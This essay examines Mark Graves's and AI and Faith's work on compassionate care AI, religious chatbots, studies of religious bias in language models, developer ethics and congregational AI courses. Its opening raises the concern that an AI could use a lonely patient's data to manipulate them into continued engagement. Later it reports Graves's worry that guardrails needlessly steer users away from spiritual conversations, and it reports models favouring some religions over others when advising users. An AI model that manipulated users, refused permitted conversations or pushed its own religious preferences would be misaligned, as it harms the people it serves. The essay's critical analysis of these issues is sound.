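The reply answers the concern about deception better than the concern about manipulation. An assistant can say openly that it is a machine and has no feelings, but it could still use what it knows about a lonely person to keep them talking. Graves and Compson recognise a related privacy risk, that patients may reveal more to a system that seems compassionate. No account of compassion can settle whether a system uses this knowledge for the patient's benefit, because that depends partly on who owns the system and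 how they make money.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to robotic care even when patients choose it and feel happier with it. He thinks a good life includes respect and real social relationships, so an old age spent entirely among robots would be dystopian. Graves and Compson agree with him about purely robotic care, but they think some robotic care is inevitable and want it to be as compassionate as possible.

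Inevitability is a weak argument here. Graves himself told ReligionWise, when speaking about the pace of AI development, that inevitability "is not a good, ethical position", though he called it part of the reality. A care home can decide how many nurses to employ, and if compassionate robots make it easier to employ fewer, their design could help bring about the future that Sparrow fears.

In the 2024 paper, Graves and Compson give a more practical answer to Shannon Vallor's warning that people may lose the practice of caring. They want AI to support human carers instead of replacing them. AI could also help carers practise mindfulness, or use virtual reality to show them what living with dementia is like.

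Even AI that only supports carers may change what they do. Kimani (2026), in *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, draws on the political theorist Joan Tronto, who divided care into attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. Kimani argues that AI turns these into sensing, oversight, optimisation and automatic feedback, respectively. Nurses may still take the blame when the system fails. The objection that AI changes the nature of care applies to Graves and Compson's design even if the machine works perfectly, and their answer about supporting carers does not fully address it.

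### Evidence about human and artificial compassion

There is reasonable evidence that compassion from people helps patients. The research that Graves and Compson review links it to better clinical outcomes, more satisfied patients and less burnout among staff. The evidence on physical health is less direct. When Sinclair and colleagues collected patients' accounts in 2016, some patients said compassion had improved their health, but more said it had improved their well-being and their relationships with staff.

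A 2022 analysis by Baguley and colleagues is more encouraging for AI. They asked what patients saw as signs that a doctor cared. Listening and paying attention came first, then following up and running tests, while body language and empathy came sixth out of seven. Software can follow up with patients, but they may not want it to replace doctors. In a 2021 YouGov survey of 19,000 people in 19 regions, only 13% preferred automation to human-led care for medical consultations.

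None of this shows that compassion from AI has the same effects. Graves and Compson say it can improve trust, communication and recovery, but they present no trial of their design and suggest these outcomes mainly as ways to evaluate future systems. Morrow and colleagues conducted a scoping review, which maps a field without formally grading the quality of each study. They screened 3,124 articles and included 197. They found AI being used for health coaching, communication training and recognising emotions, but listed its safety and clinical effectiveness among the gaps in knowledge.

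Researchers have since collected users' ratings of how empathetic chatbots seem. These ratings show whether people feel understood, which matters to a lonely patient, but not whether their health improves.

Kimani gives the example of a robot that detects agitation in a person with dementia and responds with soothing sounds and movements. The patient calms down, which looks like success, but the robot may have replaced time with a human carer. A trial of compassionate AI would therefore have to record both how calm patients are and how much human company they get.

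### Artificial chaplains and religious chatbots

Graves's definition of suffering includes spiritual loss, which doctors are not usually trained to treat. He wrote about spiritual care in a 2024 article, "Modeling Morality and Spirituality in Artificial Chaplains". Graves and Compson cite it when they suggest that AI might provide compassionate care directly in a spiritual context. They are right to be cautious, because a patient who believes that God has abandoned her may show few of the outward signs that affective computing relies on.

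Graves told ReligionWise that people take spiritual questions to chatbots partly because churches aren't meeting a need. He sees some benefits in this, since someone may feel more comfortable asking a machine a simple question and may then find it easier to approach a priest or an imam.

Graves considers apps that pose as biblical characters unacceptable because he thinks it is unethical for AI to pretend to be human. Believers who know that "Moses" is software are not exactly deceived, but they may still give its answers more authority than they deserve. The chatbot makes up new answers, unlike a costumed actor in a museum, who usually follows a script.

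Graves also worries about apps that make clear they are machines. People tend to trust computers because calculators are usually right, and language models are bad at flagging questions that are beyond them. A conversation may start superficially and gradually move far from anything the developers planned for. Some users will find such exchanges profound, but Graves points out that among millions of conversations a few will seem profound by chance, much as one slice of toast in millions will appear to show the face of Jesus.

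Training a model only on religious texts would not solve this, because there are too few of them to teach it fluent language. Graves thinks developers could instead further train a general model for spiritual health. They would still have to decide, for instance, whether an app for evangelical Christians should be trained on papal encyclicals. Users often cannot tell a carefully tested app from one built in a few days.

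### How AI models handle religion

Graves told ReligionWise he worries that general chatbots' guardrails against religious conversations or talk of suicide may also steer people away from the spiritual conversations they would want with a human counsellor.

Two relevant studies from May 2026 come from a consortium of Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities, all religious institutions with an interest in the result. But the subject does need more research. According to Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026), only 0.2% of more than 12,000 papers on AI bias address religion.

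Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked 27 models 150 questions about topics such as grief, marriage and honesty. Most of the questions came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and none asked directly about religion. Another model checked the answers and gave full marks to any that mentioned a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader, but only about 8% passed.

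The researchers also asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect an answer to mention religion. On every topic, people expected religion much more often than models mentioned it. The figures for grief were 59% and 16%, according to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith*. For personal ethics they were 45% and 5%.

These numbers exaggerate the general problem, because Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch. They also told participants to imagine a conversation between two ordinary people, so the survey did not measure what people want from a chatbot. The average rating was close to "maybe". One supposed omission was a model's failure to mention religion when asked the age of the universe. Wingate and colleagues present another answer as having no religious content, although it includes advice to talk to a "spiritual advisor".

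Wingate and colleagues conclude that models treat religion as abstract philosophy and neglect it when addressing practical troubles. Their evidence for this is mixed, because they list grief among the topics with the most religious mentions in their results section but among those with the fewest in their discussion section.

The study supports a weaker version of Graves's worry, that chatbots rarely bring up religion themselves. It doesn't show that guardrails are the cause, and it doesn't test what happens when a distressed user mentions God first, which is closer to the situation he described.

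Users did raise religion in the other study, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026). A simulated user told each of 20 models that they had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. The study covered all 182 possible moves between 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, which produced 3,640 answers. GPT 5.4 scored each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). Six people checked a sample of 28 answers, and GPT 5.4's scores were within a point of their consensus 88% of the time.

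The answers quoted by Israelsen and colleagues discuss religion freely, and one recommends prayer and scripture to a Catholic drawn to agnosticism. This is evidence against the idea that guardrails generally block the subject, although none of these simulated users was in a crisis.

The models favored some religions over others. The researchers measured this by subtracting the average score for leaving a religion from the average score for joining it. Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism scored highest, while Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism scored lowest. Grok 4.20 showed the strongest preferences. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversion in general, while the others tended to encourage it.

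Some of these differences may be justified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user that former Jehovah's Witnesses report serious psychological harm from leaving, which a good adviser might also mention. But facts about a religion can't explain why models disagree so much about it. Grok 4.20 and GPT 5.4 strongly disfavoured Buddhism, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it. Developers who build a religious chatbot on one of these models could unknowingly pass its preferences on to users unless they test for them first.

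## How religious ethics reaches developers, theologians and congregations

AI and Faith tries to reach people who work at very different speeds. In the network's review of 2025, Brenner wrote that technology workers move fast, global leaders move more slowly, and religious communities usually move at "the slower speed of inclusion". Graves therefore wants ethics in a form that developers can use quickly, and he wants theologians to keep up with what AI can already do. For congregations, the network has helped write five-week courses for groups.

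### Half an hour for ethics

Graves told ReligionWise that development cycles at the startups where he worked sometimes lasted three days, which left him perhaps half an hour to look into an ethical question. He said a developer who spent five days on it would not really be doing the job. He recalled an employee of a major technology company saying that her colleagues were scared to take a week's holiday in case they never caught up.

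Graves thinks many developers notice that their work raises moral questions, but few trained in the humanities and some don't know that ethics exists as a field. An ethicist who responds with a survey of the major theories is little help to a developer who has only 30 minutes. Ethicists also tend to hear about a problem months or years after the developers faced it.

Companies make this harder by treating ethics as compliance, a matter for the legal department. Engineers take lawyers' involvement as a sign that something has gone wrong, so they prefer to keep them away from technical work. Graves would rather present ethics as part of being a good engineer. That may appeal to people who went into AI out of curiosity, but engineers can ignore advice about good character more easily than a legal requirement.

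Graves's mentoring gives religious technology workers someone to ask, though it reaches few people at a time, mostly those who already care. He also cites the Human Genome Project, on which he worked. The US government set aside part of the project's budget for research on its ethical, legal and social implications, so ethicists could study the problems while the science was under way. He says technology companies are more likely to ask afterwards about the minimum they need to do.

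AI and Faith is also trying to create standards that developers can check their products against. Its Trust and Accountability Project covers AI applications for preaching, teaching and spiritual formation. The network ran a workshop in April 2025 at the Missional AI Conference in Dallas, an event for people who make Christian apps, and in October it brought together seven potential sponsors of a standards consortium. Developers could use a finished standard quickly, but agreeing on one takes longer. Brenner admits that this difference in speed is as much of a challenge here as in secular AI development.

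### The framework with Emanuele Ratti

An engineer can't tell from a principle like "do no harm" which data to put into a model. In *Mark Graves on Auditing Medical AI*, Graves describes a framework that he and Ratti developed to connect such principles to engineering decisions. They use the capability approach, an ethical theory associated with the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which starts from what people are actually free to do. In health care, a capability is a person's ability to turn a choice about their health into the result they want. It depends partly on the person, including whether they understand a diagnosis, and partly on outside resources such as money and transport.

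Graves gives the example of a patient with diabetes. Besides analysing her blood sugar, engineers could model whether she can afford insulin, has time to collect it and understands what high blood sugar does to her body. Clinic staff who see only that her blood sugar is high might send another reminder to take her insulin, but if the system also reports that she has no car, they might arrange a delivery. Engineers make this ethical decision early in the technical work, when they choose which data to include.

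Graves has used language-processing tools to extract social facts from doctors' notes, including discrimination, economic hardship and poor access to transport. These facts can help a clinic remove obstacles, but an insurer could use them to avoid expensive patients. The framework draws engineers' attention to patients' freedom, but someone still has to decide who may see the data.

Graves describes this kind of attention as a skill people can develop, much like a clinical skill. A trained engineer might apply it within half an hour, but the training would take longer. With funding from the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab, he has also explored how auditors could use the framework. Auditors ordinarily assess whether software complies with regulations or other stated criteria. With the framework, they would also examine how the software affects people's ability to act on their choices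 about their health.

For this project Graves was developing a tool that finds ethical concepts in documents and highlights them for further analysis. It could save an auditor time, though a company can describe a bad system in ethical terms. To find out whether the framework improves what developers build, researchers would need to give it to some teams and compare their products with those of teams that don't have it.

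### Rules for how companies build AI

Graves worked on a project that borrowed the idea of best practices from the pharmaceutical industry. Drug makers must work in clean conditions, know where their ingredients come from and repeat the same steps, so that each batch works like the last. He suggests that AI rules could likewise focus on the development process, because the models change every few months. A regulator could ask where a company got its data, whether it had permission to use it, who does the red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), and what results would stop a release.

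The analogy with drug manufacturing is incomplete because manufacturing rules ensure that each batch matches a drug already tested in clinical trials. An AI company could keep perfect records of its data and red teaming and still produce a model that nobody has shown to be safe. Regulators would need to test the models too, and Graves's questions about testing and release thresholds partly address this need.

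Graves says the Food and Drug Administration sped up medical AI, but this claim concerns a different kind of rule, the approval of individual products. He says driverless cars advanced more slowly because state governments were still working out how to regulate them.

The record fits part of this claim. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices has more than a thousand entries, most of them in radiology. But companies brought most of these devices to market by showing that they were substantially equivalent to ones already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. The ease of this test may have helped companies as much as its clarity.

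The comparison with cars also doesn't account for the difference in difficulty. A radiologist can check a program that marks a suspicious spot on a scan, while a driverless car has to act by itself in traffic. Graves is probably right that companies like to know the rules in advance, but his example can't show how much the rules contributed.

### Theologians and human uniqueness

Graves told ReligionWise that he had recently heard people at religion conferences say that AI would never do a particular thing, and then someone who worked on AI reply that it was already doing it. He didn't name the speakers or the abilities. Predictions about what AI can produce are much more likely to be disproved this way than some other claims. A theologian who says that a machine will never pray, for example, may know that it can compose a prayer, and may mean that nobody is there to pray it.

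In Graves's view, people have faced similar challenges before. The discovery that human cells resemble those of animals and plants once troubled believers, and astronomers showed that the Earth was a much smaller part of the universe than people had thought. People could still say that their reason and creativity set them apart from other animals. AI now challenges both, along with the idea that relationships are uniquely human, since some people have romantic relationships with chatbots.

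Graves thinks believers should stop basing human dignity on any of these abilities. Humans are natural beings who also have a relationship with God, he argues, and they deserve dignity "even if we're not unique or exceptional". This view also has an advantage unrelated to AI, because a person with severe dementia would have less dignity if dignity depended on reasoning.

Basing human dignity on a relationship with God gives an atheist no reason to respect anyone. And if people don't need special abilities to have dignity, a machine's lack of them is no longer a good reason to deny it dignity. Graves leaves open whether a machine could have dignity. If developers built an AI that could grow spiritually, he asked, who are people to say that God can't use it? He acknowledges that this pushes the question "off into mystery".

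Other religious thinkers still rely on human uniqueness. Drake and Emmer de Albuquerque Green, in *Faith meets code*, report that the Dalai Lama told Oxford researchers in March 2026 that AI systems cannot keep up with the human mind. They also describe the Oxford Oath for AI Practitioners, a theologically informed statement for a largely secular audience. The oath ranks people and their interests above AI and its interests, and draws on a concern for the common good that many religions share. Developers would find the oath easier to apply than Graves's view, though it does less to explain why humans should come first.

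Graves has also written about personhood in his editorials for theologians, and in 2026 he looked back on three years of generative AI. On the podcast he suggested that theologians also consider awe, which people often associate with spiritual experience. If AI's music and images begin to inspire awe, he expects people to use the technology whether or not it is ethical.

### Courses for churches and mosques

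AI has already reached many congregations. Axios reports that churches use it to personalise sermons and that pastors use it to help draft them. In October 2025, AI and Faith and the Institute for Security and Technology launched Religious Voices and Responsible AI, a project to give pastors, imams and religious teachers material about AI. They planned to start with non-denominational evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle, where large religious communities live close to the technology industry.

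By November 2026, *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, from AI and Faith and the Institute for Security and Technology, offered two free online courses, each with five units. The Muslim course has a handbook, a facilitator's guide and slides. The Christian course has a study guide, a moderator's guide and videos that discuss ethical questions through Scripture. A group can take a course over five weeks or in a weekend, and anyone willing can facilitate. In the fifth unit, members decide how to apply what they have learned, and the organisers expect them to disagree.

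The units combine technical basics with religious discussion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* (2026) lists the project's themes as knowledge and truth, accountability and justice, and the safety of fast-moving technologies. On safety, the organisers wanted to cover control, alignment and the danger of placing too much hope in systems that people don't fully understand. The launch plan also mentioned the risk that AI could manipulate believers.

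The warning about misplaced hope is a good subject for a congregation. Graves has noticed that even nonreligious people talk about advanced technology saving them, in language much like that of world religions. A pastor or an imam may be better able than an engineer to discuss what people should trust to save them.

The organisers tested the courses quickly. In late June 2026, Vish and Khan (2026), in *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together*, wrote that they would turn to the pilots over the next few months, and the courses were online by early November. The organisers thank eight local partners but name only seven:

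- Gateway City Church in San Jose
- Lake Avenue Church, Reflection Church and the Uncommon Voices Collective, all in Pasadena
- the IMAN Center in Kirkland, Washington
- Lighthouse Mosque in Oakland
- Zaytuna College in Berkeley

Each partner worked with the material for its own religion. San Jose is outside Southern California, so the organisers seem to have widened their original plan. The IMAN Center was not a completely independent tester, because Jawad Khaki, an affiliate, sits on the project's steering committee.

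Drawing on the partners' feedback, the organisers now recommend one to two hours for each Christian unit and at least an hour and a half for each Muslim one, partly to suit what each community is used to. These times help pastors plan sessions but don't show whether participants learned much. A better test would compare what people understood about AI before and after the course, and record whether any of them later took part in a public consultation.

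Graves spoke for AI and Faith at the launch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI Partners* lists him with Ali-Reza Bhojani and Kutter Callaway, a theologian at Fuller Seminary, and AI and Faith's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* names him as one of 13 experts. His research fellows also worked on the project while preparing grant proposals. This suggests that he helped organise and shape the courses, but it is unclear how much of them he wrote.

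### Policy neutrality and the Future of Life Institute

AI and Faith's research team does not advocate particular policies, but its funder, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns. In *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, the institute offers to help religious groups express their own hopes and concerns and to work with them to "resist the harms". It has also publicised a call by scientists, religious leaders and others to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

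The grant came from a Future of Life Institute programme with similar aims. *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* describes educating the public as part of a "movement" for safe AI, and the programme also paid for work to mobilise trade unions in Germany and Greece. The religious project's grant was near the top of the $100,000 to $500,000 range that the institute expected for most grants.

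A course that endorses no law can still push people towards one through its choice of topics. If a congregation spent several evenings on how people might lose control of AI and never discussed how a ban might harm patients waiting for new medicines, most members would probably leave supporting a ban. The steering committee includes Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, though members serve in a personal capacity and most of the others come from universities, religious organisations and industry. Vish and Khan, who run the project for the Institute for Security and Technology, have argued that AI use is more than a personal choice and requires national and global policy, but they did not say which policies they wanted.

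AI and Faith also has ties to the other side of the debate. Cootsona's plans for 2026 included working with a Presbyterian regional body on a grant from OpenAI, which is trying to build the systems that the Future of Life Institute wants to restrict. He says he leans slightly towards optimism about technology. Having funders with opposing interests makes it harder for either to control the network, but it doesn't make any particular course balanced. One way to judge a course's balance would be to ask a supporter and an opponent of a superintelligence ban whether it includes their best arguments.

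### Whether religion can supply principles for AI

The whole effort assumes that religions can offer something AI developers can use. Fauria (2026) reports several scholars' doubts about this in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*, an Associated Press article.

The anthropologist Webb Keane objects to treating religion as a rule book separable from the "messy, practical, ad hoc" ways people live it. He argues that trying to extract moral principles from religion in general will favour traditions that already resemble rule books, mainly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. It may also distort traditions whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics.

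Tomoko Masuzawa, a scholar of religious studies, says that people who practised what are now called Buddhism and Hinduism did not see them as clearly bounded religions before European scholars arrived. This complicates AI and Faith's plan to have a group for each of five "major world religions", although modern Buddhists and Hindus do use those names for themselves.

Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar on the board that reviews Meta's content decisions, worries that AI can mix traditions together until none of it makes sense. Living traditions, he says, learn from one another gradually. His criticism applies most clearly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views. For example, averaging two religions that disagree about war might produce a position that neither would accept.

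Separate courses for Christians and Muslims avoid the blending. Scholars of each religion helped to write them, and members discuss the questions with people who share their worship as well as their beliefs. But both religions are among those that Keane says the rule-book model favours, and both courses have the same five-unit structure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* says the organisers hope to add other communities later. They would learn more about Keane's objection by adding a tradition centred on ritual, because they might have to abandon the format for it.

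Graves's idea of a community of interpretation is a better answer in principle, because its members keep explaining their traditions to one another without reducing them to a list. Drake and Emmer de Albuquerque Green similarly say that people should look for common ground between traditions instead of assuming it exists. But these conversations take time, and Graves's developer has only half an hour. Guidance short enough for that developer will probably look like the extracted principles that Keane criticises.

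Graves and his colleagues have taken this risk themselves by proposing compassion as a shared value for AI. They can reduce the risk by keeping the religious scholars involved after the developers receive their summary, so that someone can object when a system applies compassion badly.

### What AI companies have done

Companies have started to consult religious leaders directly. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI joined representatives of Hindu, Sikh, Bahá'í, Greek Orthodox, Latter-day Saint and other groups at the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities arranged the meeting and plans more in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who is helping lead the effort, hopes companies will eventually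 follow a shared set of norms.

Anthropic has done the most publicly to consult religious thinkers. It says it has met scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Meghan Sullivan, a Notre Dame philosopher who attended one of its meetings, told Fauria that the company engaged with religion more rigorously than others she had spoken to. Anthropic says it doesn't want its Claude models to follow any one tradition and is looking for "careful, accumulated thinking" about how good character forms. Asking how character forms suits virtue ethics and is less open to Keane's criticism than searching for rules, although Carozza's worry about blending still applies.

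Some critics think these meetings distract from more important issues. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, suspects that companies turned to religion after failing to find universal ethical principles. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, says the discussion assumes that companies will build these systems, when people should first ask whether they want them. AI and Faith's courses at least give congregations a chance to discuss that question, since members choose their own response in the last unit.

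The Inquirer reports that religious and ethics leaders helped with the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, but it doesn't connect that work to Graves or AI and Faith. It also says it is unclear how far companies act on religious leaders' advice.

In AI and Faith's strongest claim about its own influence, Brenner's review credits two of the network's advisors at Microsoft, Glen Weyl and Ben Olsen, with efforts that led to the company's Technology for Religious Empowerment initiative. But the results he lists are a survey of religious leaders, a conference panel and a discussion network, none of which is a change to an AI system. There is no clear public evidence that any company has changed how it builds or trains AI because of Graves's research or AI and Faith's work.
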